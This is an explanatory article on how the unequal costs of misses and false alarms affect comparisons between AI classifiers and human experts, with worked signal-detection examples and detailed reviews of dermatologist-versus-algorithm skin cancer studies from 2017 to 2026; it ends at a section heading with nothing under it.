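# Comparing AI with human experts when the experts weigh errors differently from the score

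## How the cost of an error changes what an expert decides

Researchers who compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with human experts usually give both the same cases, with known answers, and count how many each gets right. Whichever has the higher accuracy, or share of right answers, normally counts as the better performer. Researchers have run comparisons of this general kind on skin lesions, chest X-rays, bail decisions, biology questions and programming tasks.

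Accuracy counts every error equally, but experts rarely do. Removing a harmless mole leaves the patient with a small scar and a few anxious days, while missing a melanoma may lead to the patient's death. A careful dermatologist therefore removes many moles that are probably harmless, and a test scored on accuracy marks her wrong for each one that is. An AI system tuned for accuracy treats both errors alike, so it can outscore her without being any better at telling melanomas from harmless moles. She may also score lower because she is worse at telling them apart, and nobody can tell from accuracy alone which explanation is right.

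### Errors and what they cost

In a yes-or-no decision about a condition, the decision-maker can err by clearing someone who has it (a false negative, or miss) or flagging someone who does not (a false positive, or false alarm). Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the decision-maker flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the decision-maker clears. Prevalence is the share of people examined who have the condition.

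A loss is a rule that assigns a cost to each kind of error. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) mentions costs other than money, such as wasted time and the severity of an illness. It also shows that for a yes-or-no decision, any table of costs can be reduced to a single number without changing which decision is best. That number is the cost ratio r, which is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Accuracy is the loss with r equal to 1.

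Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, which hardly anyone would defend for a serious decision. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the example of classifying mushrooms, where mistaking a poisonous one for an edible one is far worse than the reverse. They add that it is hard to think of any field in which the two errors matter equally. Accuracy is also misleading when cases are rare. If non-cases outnumber cases by 999 to 1, a rule that always answers "no" is right 99.9% of the time but finds none of the cases.

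In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, the machine-learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT, accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers, and more than half the papers used it. Flores and colleagues object that, in criminal sentencing, a system tuned for accuracy treats a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad, which most legal and ethical traditions reject.

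### The threshold that minimizes expected cost

Suppose a doctor looks at a lesion and judges that it is cancer with probability p. Write c_FP for the cost of a false alarm and c_FN for the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If she flags the lesion, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so her expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If she clears it, her expected cost is p × c_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

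(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), and therefore

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN) = 1 / (1 + r).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which she should act. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad, it is 1/11, or about 9%, and if a miss is 19 times as bad, it is 5%. Prevalence does not appear in the formula because p already reflects it. A doctor who knows that cancers are rare will start from a lower p.

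Medicine has had its own version since Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, based the choice between treating, testing and waiting on the probability of disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate their treatment threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is what a sick patient gains from treatment and H is what a healthy patient loses by it. B/H is the cost ratio. The formula gives the threshold a doctor should use for her values of B and H, but it is a poor guide to what doctors actually do. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that thresholds in practice are often far from the calculated ones, partly because people do not maximize expected value and partly because the original model left out how much a given patient minds the harms of treatment. Still, experts seem to lean in the direction the formula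 implies. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, estimate that radiologists on average treat a missed pneumonia as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, which would put the threshold near 13%.

It can therefore be right to act as though something were true while believing that it is probably false. Elkan gives the example of a bank that blocks a large card payment which is most likely legitimate. Standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy, so they implicitly use a threshold of 50%. A doctor with a 9% threshold will disagree with such an algorithm about every lesion whose probability of being malignant is between 9% and 50%, even if they agree exactly on that probability. Most of those lesions are benign, so the algorithm is correct in most of the disagreements.

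### One thousand lesions

The distinction between skill and threshold comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s for electronic signals and psychologists later adopted. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate it with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to go with high pressure in the eye. In their example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A pressure between 10 and 40 could come from either, so any cutoff in that range produces errors. The more the two distributions overlap, the less accurately anyone can tell diseased eyes from healthy ones by pressure alone. The choice of cutoff is separate, and a higher one flags fewer healthy eyes but misses more diseased ones.

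An invented example shows how much an expert's weighting of errors can affect decisions. Two doctors examine the same 1,000 lesions, of which 50 are cancers. Each doctor rates how suspicious each lesion looks as a number. These ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for benign lesions and 2 for cancers. This is true for both doctors, so they are equally skilled. One doctor wants to make as few mistakes as possible. The other wants to minimize total harm and considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm.

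Before a doctor examines a lesion, the odds that it is cancer are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A signal of x multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often cancers produce that signal than benign lesions do. For these two distributions, it equals e^(2x − 2). The error-minimizer flags a lesion once the odds pass 1 to 1, which requires a likelihood ratio above 19, or a signal above 2.47. The cost-minimizer flags it once the odds pass 1 to 10, which requires a likelihood ratio above 1.9, or a signal above 1.32. The table adds a third doctor, who clears every lesion without looking.

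| | Error-minimizer | Cost-minimizer | Clears every lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | 50% | 9.1% | none |
| Cancers missed (of 50) | 34 | 12 | 50 |
| False alarms (of 950) | 6 | 89 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 32% | 75% | 0% |
| Specificity | 99.3% | 90.7% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| Total cost at ten to one | 347 | 213 | 500 |

The error-minimizer is the most accurate, six points ahead of the cost-minimizer, and the doctor who never looks is a close second. The order changes when a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, and the cost-minimizer's total cost is then 39% below the error-minimizer's. The cost-minimizer finds about 22 more cancers but raises about 82 more false alarms, or 3.8 for each extra cancer. Its results are therefore better for anyone who thinks a miss is more than 3.8 times as bad as a false alarm, and worse for anyone who puts the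 ratio lower.

Signal detection theory also offers a way to recover the shared skill from the results. *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, a 2026 paper that applies the theory to when language models act, gives the standard formulas. Skill is d′ = z(H) − z(FA), and the placement of the cutoff is c = −½ × (z(H) + z(FA)), where H is the hit rate (the sensitivity), FA is the false-alarm rate (one minus the specificity) and z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. A higher c means more reluctance to act. The error-minimizer and the cost-minimizer both have a d′ of 2.0, but c is 1.47 for the error-minimizer and 0.32 for the cost-minimizer.

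Prevalence also matters, because a test set may contain a much higher proportion of cancers than a clinic sees. Suppose half the lesions were cancers and both doctors knew it. With the same skill and priorities as before, each doctor would need a much weaker signal to reach the same probability of cancer. The error-minimizer would now catch 84% of cancers at a specificity of 84%, while the cost-minimizer would catch 98% of cancers but also flag 56% of the benign lesions. A doctor who did not know the prevalence was higher and used her usual cutoff from the clinic would keep her usual sensitivity and specificity, and would make more errors than necessary.

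### When one decision-maker is better at any cost ratio

Each doctor's pair of sensitivity and specificity is an operating point. As a doctor moves her threshold from very strict to very lenient, her operating point moves from flagging nobody to flagging everybody, tracing the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The error-minimizer and the cost-minimizer are at different points on the same curve. The curve is conventionally plotted with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, so better performance is toward the top left.

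It is hard to tell from two points alone whether they lie on the same curve. Swets and colleagues give an example from mammography, in which one threshold gives a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, while a more lenient one gives rates of 95% and 50%. They point out that without the curve, nobody can know whether these results reflect different levels of skill or the same one. If the signals are normally distributed with equal spread, d′ is 1.68 for the first threshold and 1.64 for the second, so the skill is practically the same. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about the signals, which may not hold in practice.

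The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarizes the whole curve as the probability that a randomly chosen case looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both doctors in the example have an AUC of 0.92. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, measures performance at one operating point. It is 66% for the error-minimizer and 83% for the cost-minimizer. Balanced accuracy also implies a cost ratio, although people often use it as a neutral correction for rare conditions. With 19 benign lesions for every cancer, one missed cancer lowers it as much as 19 false alarms do.

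A decision-maker whose ROC curve is nowhere below another's can do at least as well under every loss. Whatever operating point the other prefers, the one with the higher curve can find at least as many true cases at the same false-alarm rate, and finding more true cases without adding false alarms cannot increase the loss, whatever r is. Chan and colleagues define one radiologist as more skilled than another exactly when her ROC curve lies on or above the other's everywhere.

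The guarantee covers what a skilled decision-maker can achieve, but she can lose that advantage by placing her threshold badly. A less skilled doctor in the same example has signals for cancers and benign lesions that lie only 1.5 standard deviations apart, but she sets her threshold for a cost ratio of ten to one. She misses about 19 cancers and raises 113 false alarms. Her accuracy of 86.8% is the lowest in the example, yet her total cost is about 300, below the more skilled error-minimizer's 347. She also flags 145 lesions, compared with the cost-minimizer's 126, although both weigh errors the same way. Chan and colleagues point out that when misses are costlier than false alarms, a radiologist with noisier information may do well to diagnose more patients. A high flagging rate is therefore weak evidence of how heavily someone weighs misses.

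Often the curves cross, and then neither decision-maker is better outright. Provost and Fawcett give an example with 100 items, half of them positive. One method identifies 20 of the positives for certain, ranks them at the top and orders the rest at random. Another identifies 20 of the negatives for certain, ranks them at the bottom and orders the rest at random. Both have an AUC of 0.7, and at equal costs both make 30 errors at their best threshold, so their accuracy is also the same. But if a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the method that identifies negatives is better. It can flag everything except those 20 negatives, at a cost of 30, while the other method's best option is to flag all 100 items, at a cost of 50. If a false alarm costs ten times as much as a miss, the method that identifies positives is better.

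ROC curves often cross in practice. Provost and Fawcett looked at ten standard datasets and found only one on which a single learning algorithm had the highest curve throughout. A system with the larger area under the curve (AUC) may therefore still be the worse choice at the cost ratio that matters. AUC is popular all the same, and it was the most common measure at CHIL, the health conference in the survey by Flores and colleagues. The survey also relays a deeper criticism from the statistician David Hand, that the AUC averages over thresholds according to how the model's own scores are spread. In effect, the weight given to a missed cancer then depends on the model's scores, when patients and doctors ought to decide it.

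### Three reasons for a low expert score

An expert who scores below a machine may have less skill, use a different threshold, or be working on a different task or with different information. More training might help an expert who has less skill. A threshold that suits the patients needs no correction, and a mismatch in task or information is a fault in the comparison.

Lower skill and a different threshold are easier to tell apart, provided the researchers publish the machine's whole ROC curve and the expert's sensitivity and specificity. If the expert's operating point falls on the machine's curve, the machine could reproduce her results by moving its threshold, and the gap in accuracy reflects priorities. If her point lies below the curve, the machine could match her false-alarm rate and find more of the cancers, which is better whatever the relative costs of the two errors. A point below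 the curve usually means lower skill on those cases, although an expert who applies her threshold unevenly will also land below the curve she is capable of. Readers can't make this comparison if a study reports only two accuracy figures.

The third reason is that a study may give an expert different choices and less information than she has at work. Swets and colleagues note that doctors often have to decide whether to act, and that each possible action, such as another image, an earlier follow-up visit or a biopsy, may have its own threshold. A doctor who answers "biopsy" has not said "cancer", but a study that has only the labels "malignant" and "benign" will mark her wrong when the lesion proves harmless. Swets and colleagues also count roughly 20 variables that can bear on a radiologist's diagnosis of breast cancer, among them the patient's age, earlier biopsies and changes since the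 last mammogram. If the researchers show her only a single image, her signals for cancers and non-cancers overlap more than they do at work, and her ROC curve drops. Her curve then looks just like that of a less skilled radiologist, and readers have to check how the researchers set up the test to see that missing information might explain it.

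## Dermatologists and image classifiers in 2017 and 2018

Some of the earliest reports that a neural network, a program that learns to classify from labelled examples, had equalled or beaten specialists came from dermatology. Those networks are now of historical interest, and researchers have since tested newer systems against 652 physicians. The early studies remain useful because they compared individual dermatologists with a network's whole ROC curve. In one study, the same dermatologists gave both a diagnosis and a decision about a biopsy.

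### A biopsy question scored as a diagnosis

Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, took an image-recognition network already trained on about 1.28 million general photographs and trained it further on 127,463 images of skin disease. For each new image, the network gives a probability that the lesion is malignant. The researchers ran three tests on images whose diagnosis came from a biopsy. Two used ordinary photographs, and the third used dermoscopy, in which a lit magnifying lens shows structures that the naked eye misses.

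| Test | Malignant | Benign | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common skin cancers (carcinomas) or harmless growths, photographs | 65 | 70 | 25 |
| Melanomas or moles, photographs | 33 | 97 | 22 |
| Melanomas or moles, dermoscopy | 71 | 40 | 21 |

For each image, dermatologists said whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion, or reassure the patient. Esteva and colleagues counted biopsy or treatment as a call of "malignant" and reassurance as a call of "benign".

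Each dermatologist gave one answer per image, so her results make a single point on the graph. The network produced probabilities, which let the researchers draw its full ROC curve. The area under the curve was above 0.91 in all three tests, and most of the dermatologists' points fell below the curve. The researchers also plotted an average dermatologist for each test, but a later reanalysis questioned that average because it combined dermatologists with different thresholds.

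Du‐Harpur, Watt and colleagues (2020), in *What is AI?*, a review for practising dermatologists, object to the scoring because a decision to biopsy reflects risk, not a definite judgement that the lesion is malignant. This objection would be very damaging to a comparison of plain accuracy, but in these tests Esteva and colleagues compared each dermatologist with the network's curve. A dermatologist who is as skilled as the network would not fall below that curve just because she is more cautious.

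In a separate analysis, the researchers also asked dermatologists whether each lesion was malignant or benign, and the results were similar. The network scored just over one standard deviation above the dermatologists' average for carcinomas, and just under one above it in both melanoma tests. The researchers call this question "somewhat unnatural" because the only decision a dermatologist can act on in the clinic is whether to biopsy or treat. That is a fair reason to prefer the biopsy question, and equally a reason not to read the specificity measured with it as a rate of mistaken diagnoses.

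The format gives the network one advantage, because each dermatologist had to choose a threshold before knowing any answers, while a reader of the graph can pick whichever point on the network's curve suits the comparison. In a test with 33 melanomas, each one accounts for about three percentage points of sensitivity, so a dermatologist just below the curve may be there because of one or two lesions. The curve was fairly stable, and the area under it changed by less than 0.03 when the researchers ran the network on larger sets of 707, 225 and 1,010 images.

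The paper also compares accuracy, and there the threshold is a real concern. Esteva and colleagues had two dermatologists sort 180 images into benign, malignant and non-tumour conditions. The network scored 72.1% and the dermatologists 65.6% and 66.0%. On a finer sort into nine groups, the network scored 55.4% and the dermatologists 53.3% and 55.0%. In the nine-way sort, both the network and the dermatologists often confused melanomas with moles, but the dermatologists erred on the side of calling them malignant, as one would expect of people whose work involves trying not to miss melanomas. Esteva and colleagues treated these scores as inconclusive for a separate reason, which was that biopsies had not confirmed all the labels.

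### Eight dermatologists who answered both questions

A 2016 competition organized by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration produced better data on how a dermatologist's answers change with the question. *Skin Lesion Analysis toward Melanoma Detection* (Gutman, Codella and colleagues, 2016) describes the contest. Teams received 900 dermoscopy images for training and scored each of 379 test images from 0 (benign) to 1 (malignant). The test images included 75 melanomas, and 25 teams entered the part of the contest that required them to classify lesions from the images alone.

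The winning entry had an accuracy of 85.5%, but calling every lesion benign would have scored 80.2%. It had a specificity of 94.1% and a sensitivity of 50.7%, so it missed 37 of the 75 melanomas.

Marchetti, Codella and colleagues (2018), in *Results of the 2016 International Skin Imaging Collaboration International Symposium on Biomedical Imaging challenge*, showed 100 of the test images to eight experienced dermatologists from four countries. The images showed 50 melanomas, 44 moles and 6 lentigines, which are harmless dark spots. The dermatologists saw no patient history and had no time limit. For each image, they first said whether the lesion was benign or malignant, and then whether they would biopsy it or leave it alone.

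The eight dermatologists averaged 82% sensitivity and 59% specificity for the diagnosis. For the biopsy decision, which the study calls management, sensitivity rose to 89% and specificity fell to 47%. The doctors and images were the same, so the change came from the question. The table gives the results for three individual dermatologists and the average of all eight. Its last column counts a missed melanoma as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

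| Dermatologist and question | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed (of 50) | False alarms (of 50) | Accuracy | Cost at ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1, diagnosis | 68% | 72% | 16 | 14 | 70% | 174 |
| No. 1, management | 72% | 68% | 14 | 16 | 70% | 156 |
| No. 2, diagnosis | 68% | 66% | 16 | 17 | 67% | 177 |
| No. 2, management | 86% | 40% | 7 | 30 | 63% | 100 |
| No. 7, diagnosis | 82% | 58% | 9 | 21 | 70% | 111 |
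| No. 7, management | 100% | 32% | 0 | 34 | 66% | 34 |
| Average, diagnosis | 82% | 59% | 9 | 20.5 | 70.5% | 110.5 |
| Average, management | 89% | 47% | 5.5 | 26.5 | 68% | 81.5 |

When the question changed, dermatologists no. 2 and no. 7 each caught 9 more melanomas but raised 13 more false alarms, which lowered their accuracy by four points. Dermatologist no. 1's results hardly changed, and this dermatologist seems to treat "malignant" and "needs a biopsy" as nearly the same judgment.

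The signal detection formulas confirm that dermatologist no. 2 changed her threshold while her skill stayed about the same. Her d′, which measures skill, is 0.88 for diagnosis and 0.83 for management. Her c, which measures reluctance to flag a lesion, drops from −0.03 to −0.67. For dermatologist no. 1, d′ is 1.05 both times. The formulas don't work for dermatologist no. 7's management answers, because a sensitivity of 100% would make d′ infinite.

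Even when they were only giving a diagnosis, the eight dermatologists leaned toward caution. They agreed unanimously on 44 of the 100 lesions and were unanimously wrong about five, all of them benign lesions they called malignant.

### The price of 24 missed melanomas

The contest used 0.5 as the threshold between benign and malignant. At that threshold, the winning algorithm had a sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of 92% on the 100 images, which makes its accuracy 72%. The dermatologists' management decisions were 68% accurate, so the algorithm won by four percentage points on the usual measure.

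It also missed 24 of the 50 melanomas, while the dermatologists would have left 5.5 on average without a biopsy. In exchange it raised 4 false alarms to their 26.5. With r as the cost ratio, the dermatologists cost less when

5.5r + 26.5 < 24r + 4,

which works out to r > 22.5 / 18.5, or about 1.2. Anyone who thinks that missing a melanoma is even 25% worse than an unnecessary biopsy should prefer the dermatologists' decisions to the algorithm's at this setting. At ten to one the algorithm's total cost is 244 and theirs is 81.5.

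The algorithm could also be used at a lower threshold, where it detected 82% of the melanomas with a specificity of 62%. At that setting it missed 9 melanomas and raised 19 false alarms, compared with 24 missed and 4 false alarms at the 0.5 threshold. Both settings produce 28 errors and therefore 72% accuracy, although the 0.5 threshold misses 15 more melanomas. The training images may partly explain why that threshold worked poorly, since only about 19% of them were melanomas. A system trained on that proportion will tend to underestimate the probability of melanoma in a test set where half the lesions are melanomas.

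The break-even ratio of 1.2 depends on that unusual mix. Suppose the sensitivities and specificities stayed the same but only 5% of lesions were melanomas, as in a group of 1,000 lesions with 50 melanomas. The misses would not change, at 24 for the algorithm and 5.5 for the dermatologists. But there would now be 950 benign lesions instead of 50, so the algorithm would raise 76 false alarms and the dermatologists about 504. The dermatologists would catch 18.5 more melanomas at the price of 427.5 more false alarms, or about 23 for each. In general,

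break-even r = (difference in specificity / difference in sensitivity) × (benign lesions / melanomas).

The first factor is 45 points divided by 37 points, or about 1.22, regardless of the mix of cases. The second factor is 1 in the test set and 19 at 5% prevalence, so the product of the two rises from about 1.22 in the test set to about 23 at 5% prevalence.

The dermatologists' caution is clearly worthwhile in the test set but debatable at 5% prevalence. Du‐Harpur and colleagues recommend that studies report how many biopsies it takes to find one melanoma, which is a more familiar way to express the same tradeoff. In the imagined group of 1,000, the dermatologists would need about 12 biopsies for each melanoma they found and the algorithm about 4. When the dermatologists went from diagnosis to management decisions, they added 1.7 false alarms for each extra melanoma they found in the test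 set, but they would add about 33 at 5% prevalence.

These projections probably understate the dermatologists' performance. The test included only benign lesions that had been removed and examined by a pathologist, so most of the easy ones were missing. Marchetti and colleagues think it reasonable to infer that dermatologists correctly classify more than 99.9% of all benign skin lesions in routine practice. A real clinic with 5% melanomas would see many lesions that no dermatologist would consider removing, so the dermatologists' specificity there would be far above 47%. They might also be less quick to biopsy if they knew that melanomas were rare. The figure of 23 illustrates how strongly the answer depends on prevalence, but it is not an estimate of what happens in a clinic.

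Giving every missed melanoma the same weight is also a simplification. Of the 50 melanomas, 19 were in situ, meaning that they had not grown below the top layer of the skin, and 31 were invasive. When giving a diagnosis, the dermatologists caught 68% of the in situ melanomas and 89% of the invasive ones. About six of their nine misses were therefore in situ melanomas, for which a delay is usually less dangerous.

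Weighting errors by their seriousness doesn't always favour the doctors. Marchetti and colleagues also describe a 2015 experiment by Ferris and others with 65 lesions, 25 of them melanomas. The computer had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 42.5%, against 70.8% and 58.7% for a group of 30 dermatologists, trainees and physician assistants. Both were about 63% accurate, with the humans very slightly ahead. But the computer missed one melanoma, while the humans missed about seven on average and raised roughly 6.5 fewer false alarms. The computer therefore did better if a missed melanoma is counted as more than about 1.03 times as bad as a false alarm.

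### Comparing at the same sensitivity

Defenders of the algorithms reasonably reply that a threshold is easy to change, so the fair way to compare them with dermatologists is to set the algorithm to the dermatologists' sensitivity and count how many benign lesions each correctly identifies. Marchetti and colleagues made this their main comparison. They also tried five ways of combining the scores of all 25 teams, three of which had to be trained on the 279 contest images that the dermatologists had not seen.

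| | Specificity at 82% sensitivity | Specificity at 89% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 59% (diagnosis) | 47% (management) |
| Winning algorithm | 62% | 38% |
| Fifth-placed algorithm | 60% | 52% |
| Simple average of all 25 | 78% | 66% |
| Average of a selected 16 | 76% | 64% |
| Most complex trained combination | 68% | 34% |

The winning algorithm's four-point lead in accuracy disappears at 89% sensitivity. At that setting it cleared fewer benign lesions than the dermatologists did, and its accuracy would be 63.5% to their 68%. The differences between them could be due to chance at both sensitivity settings (P = .68 and P = .22). There were only 50 benign lesions, so the nine-point gap in the share cleared at 89% sensitivity amounts to four or five lesions.

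The combination that Marchetti and colleagues ranked first, the average of 16 selected algorithms, still outperformed the dermatologists when both had 89% sensitivity. It correctly identified 64% of the benign lesions, compared with the dermatologists' 47%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (P = .02). It raised about 18 false alarms to the dermatologists' 26.5 and missed the same number of melanomas, so the dermatologists' priorities can't explain the gap.

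The researchers fitted the combination to images from the same contest. They used the other 279 test images to choose the 16 algorithms, then ranked the five combinations on the same 100 images that the dermatologists judged. This fitting evidently did not produce the combination's advantage, because simply averaging all 25 scores, which involves no fitting, did slightly better, at 66%, and the most heavily fitted method fell to 34%.

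All the teams had trained on images from the same archive as the test, which may have inflated their scores, because networks often do worse on images from elsewhere. Du‐Harpur and colleagues mention a skin lesion network with a reported AUC of 0.91. When other researchers tried it on 100 lesions from a collection that was new to it, it diagnosed only 29 correctly. In the teams' test, some of the eight dermatologists also did better than any algorithm or combination.

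Two other figures from this contest exaggerate the machines' lead. Marchetti and colleagues report an ROC area of 0.86 for the best combination and 0.71 for the dermatologists. The 0.86 is the area under a full curve, but the 0.71 is the dermatologists' balanced accuracy, which equals the area under two straight lines drawn from the corners of the graph to their single point. A curve that bulges outward through the same point has a larger area under it. By balanced accuracy, the combination scores 0.79, so nearly half of the gap comes from measuring the two sides differently.

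The other figure is in an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Deep learning ensembles for melanoma recognition in dermoscopy images* (2016). Codella, Nguyen and colleagues compared their system with the average of eight expert dermatologists on 100 of the contest's images, and reported 76% accuracy for the system and 70.5% for the dermatologists. At an equal sensitivity of 82%, the system's specificity was 62% and the dermatologists' was 59%. Half the images were melanomas, so that difference accounts for 1.5 points of the system's 5.5-point lead in accuracy. The other four points came from running the system at a different threshold.

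The contest's scoring had already influenced which algorithm the dermatologists were compared with. The organizers ranked entries by average precision, which summarizes precision, the share of flagged lesions that are melanomas, over all levels of sensitivity, including levels far too low for any clinic. Møllersen, Zortea and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of computer systems and ranking criteria for automatic melanoma detection*, re-ranked the 25 entries by their specificity at high sensitivity. The winner fell to 11th place at 95% sensitivity and to 15th at 98%. The entry that came first at both levels had placed 11th in the contest. At 98% sensitivity, it correctly classified 33% of the benign lesions as benign, compared with 9.5% for the winner, according to Gutman and colleagues.

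Møllersen and colleagues argue that contests should rank systems by specificity at a sensitivity of at least 95%, because missing a melanoma does much more harm than a false alarm. They acknowledge that such rankings are fragile in small test sets. With 75 melanomas, a sensitivity of 99% allows only one miss, so a single unusual lesion can change the ranking. Still, the winning teams had aimed for the score the organizers announced. Marchetti and colleagues similarly note that nobody had tuned the algorithms in their own comparison for a sensitivity that a dermatologist would accept.

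### Fifty-eight dermatologists, and then 96

*Man against machine* (Haenssle, Fink and colleagues, 2018) compared a network at matched sensitivity with a larger group of 58 dermatologists, who also judged 100 images. From dermoscopy alone, the dermatologists' diagnoses had an average sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 71.3%. At the same sensitivity, the network's specificity was 82.5%. The press release, carried by Medical Xpress as *Man against machine* (2018), reports that at the dermatologists' specificity, the network caught 95% of the melanomas. Both comparisons show that the network was more skilled on those images. The paper's headline areas, 0.86 for the network and 0.79 for the dermatologists, again compare the area under a full curve with balanced accuracy.

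Fewer than a third of the dermatologists had under two years' experience with dermoscopy, and over half had more than five. The experienced dermatologists did better, but their average was still below the network's. However, the researchers had deliberately picked difficult lesions, and the dermatologists knew that no patient's life depended on their answers. It is hard to say whether this lack of consequences raised or lowered their threshold for biopsy.

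Four weeks later, the same dermatologists saw the cases again, now with close-up photographs and the patient's age, sex and lesion position. Their average sensitivity rose to 88.9% and their specificity to 75.7%, although the rise in sensitivity could be due to chance. Changing their diagnostic threshold would not have raised both, which suggests that the extra information helped. The network still did better, with a specificity of 82.5%, using only the dermoscopy image.

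The dermatologists' management decisions were a secondary outcome in 2018, but the same group made them the main outcome in *Man against machine reloaded* (Haenssle, Fink and colleagues, 2020). In that study, 96 dermatologists assessed 100 cases covering a wider range of skin conditions, and the researchers compared them with a commercial network approved for the European market. The researchers set the network's threshold beforehand, using 400 separate images, to match the specificity of the dermatologists' management decisions. With full case information, those decisions had a sensitivity of 94.1% at a specificity of 80.4%. The network's sensitivity was 95.0%, which was not significantly different. With the dermoscopy image alone, the sensitivity of the dermatologists' decisions was 89.0%, clearly lower than the network's.

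The type of question mattered in a way it had not for Marchetti's eight. From dermoscopy alone, the 96 dermatologists had a sensitivity of 83.8% and a specificity of 77.6% when they gave a diagnosis, and 89.0% and 80.7% when they decided how to manage the lesion. A more cautious threshold cannot explain a rise in both figures. Haenssle and colleagues suggest that dermatologists are more practised at deciding on treatment than at sorting lesions into two classes, and they recommend that future studies use management decisions as the primary outcome.

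The scoring may also have helped the dermatologists. They could choose a follow-up visit instead of treatment or no action, and the researchers counted follow-up as correct for both benign lesions and actinic keratoses, rough patches that occasionally turn into cancer. When giving a diagnosis, dermatologists had to call an actinic keratosis malignant or premalignant to be correct. When choosing what to do next, a dermatologist who was unsure whether a patch was benign or an actinic keratosis could choose follow-up and be correct in both cases.

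## 652 physicians and three AI systems in 2026

The 2017 and 2018 studies mostly asked dermatologists to tell melanomas from moles. Luc Thomas, a French dermatologist, said his team thought such tests were unfair to humans because patients arrive with many other conditions (HMP Global Learning Network, *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis*). His team's comparison, *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, 2026), used 1,117 cases that included rare cancers and harmless growths that resemble cancer. Each case came with the patient's history, an ordinary photograph and a dermoscopic image.

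The 652 physicians each took an online self-assessment of 100 cases drawn from the collection. Some took it more than once, for a total of 1,092 runs. The physicians' median age was 33, so many were early in their careers. General practitioners also took the test in *Taking an Online Dermoscopy Test Improves the Practice* (Anriot, Durand and colleagues, 2026).

One of the three AI systems was an older neural network. The other two were versions of PanDerm, a foundation model, which is a large network that learns general features from many images before researchers adapt it to a task. One version used only the dermoscopic image, and the other also used the photographs and patient details. The main measure was how often the physicians and the AI systems chose the right diagnosis from nine categories.

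| | Accuracy on nine diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Physicians with under 1 year of dermoscopy experience | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with over 10 years | 74.2% |
| Older neural network | 56.7% |
| PanDerm, image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photographs and patient details | 66.3% |

The most experienced physicians scored highest, but by only two points, and their scores had a standard deviation of 5.7 points. If those scores were roughly normally distributed, more than a third of these physicians scored below the image-only model's average. That model did about as well as physicians with three to ten years' experience.

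The image-only model did best on the simpler question of whether a lesion was benign or malignant. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the physicians, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*.

### Why the ranking changed

Accuracy on nine diagnoses counts every wrong label equally. Calling a melanoma a basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, lowers the score as much as calling it a mole, but only the second mistake is likely to leave the melanoma in place.

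A small test of newer systems shows how much the weighting of errors can matter. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, Lynch (2026) gave 200 biopsied lesions to two general-purpose AI models and to an older type of image network that he had trained on skin lesions. The network named 13 of the 30 melanomas correctly, while GPT-6 Astra, one of the general models, named 8. But GPT-6 Astra called another 14 melanomas basal cell carcinomas, so it gave at least 22 of the 30 a diagnosis that would call for treatment. The network did so for at most 16, because it called the other 14 harmless. However, GPT-6 Astra was much worse than the network at recognizing harmless lesions, and got only 29 of 100 right.

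PanDerm's errors probably included many harmless mix-ups too. It classified 94% of the benign lesions as benign, so a balanced accuracy of 0.82 implies a sensitivity of about 2 × 0.82 − 0.94, or 70%. If half the cases were malignant, it would have mistaken benign for malignant or the reverse in about 18% of them all, well below the 28% it misdiagnosed.

The two headline results also compare the model with different groups, since the 74.2% is for the most experienced physicians and the 0.65 is for all physicians. The model beat the average physician on both questions, so the ranking changed between questions only when the model was compared with the most experienced physicians. In *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, McNulty (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the image-only model had the highest balanced accuracy, while the most experienced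 readers had the best sensitivity.

### The average physician missed more cancers

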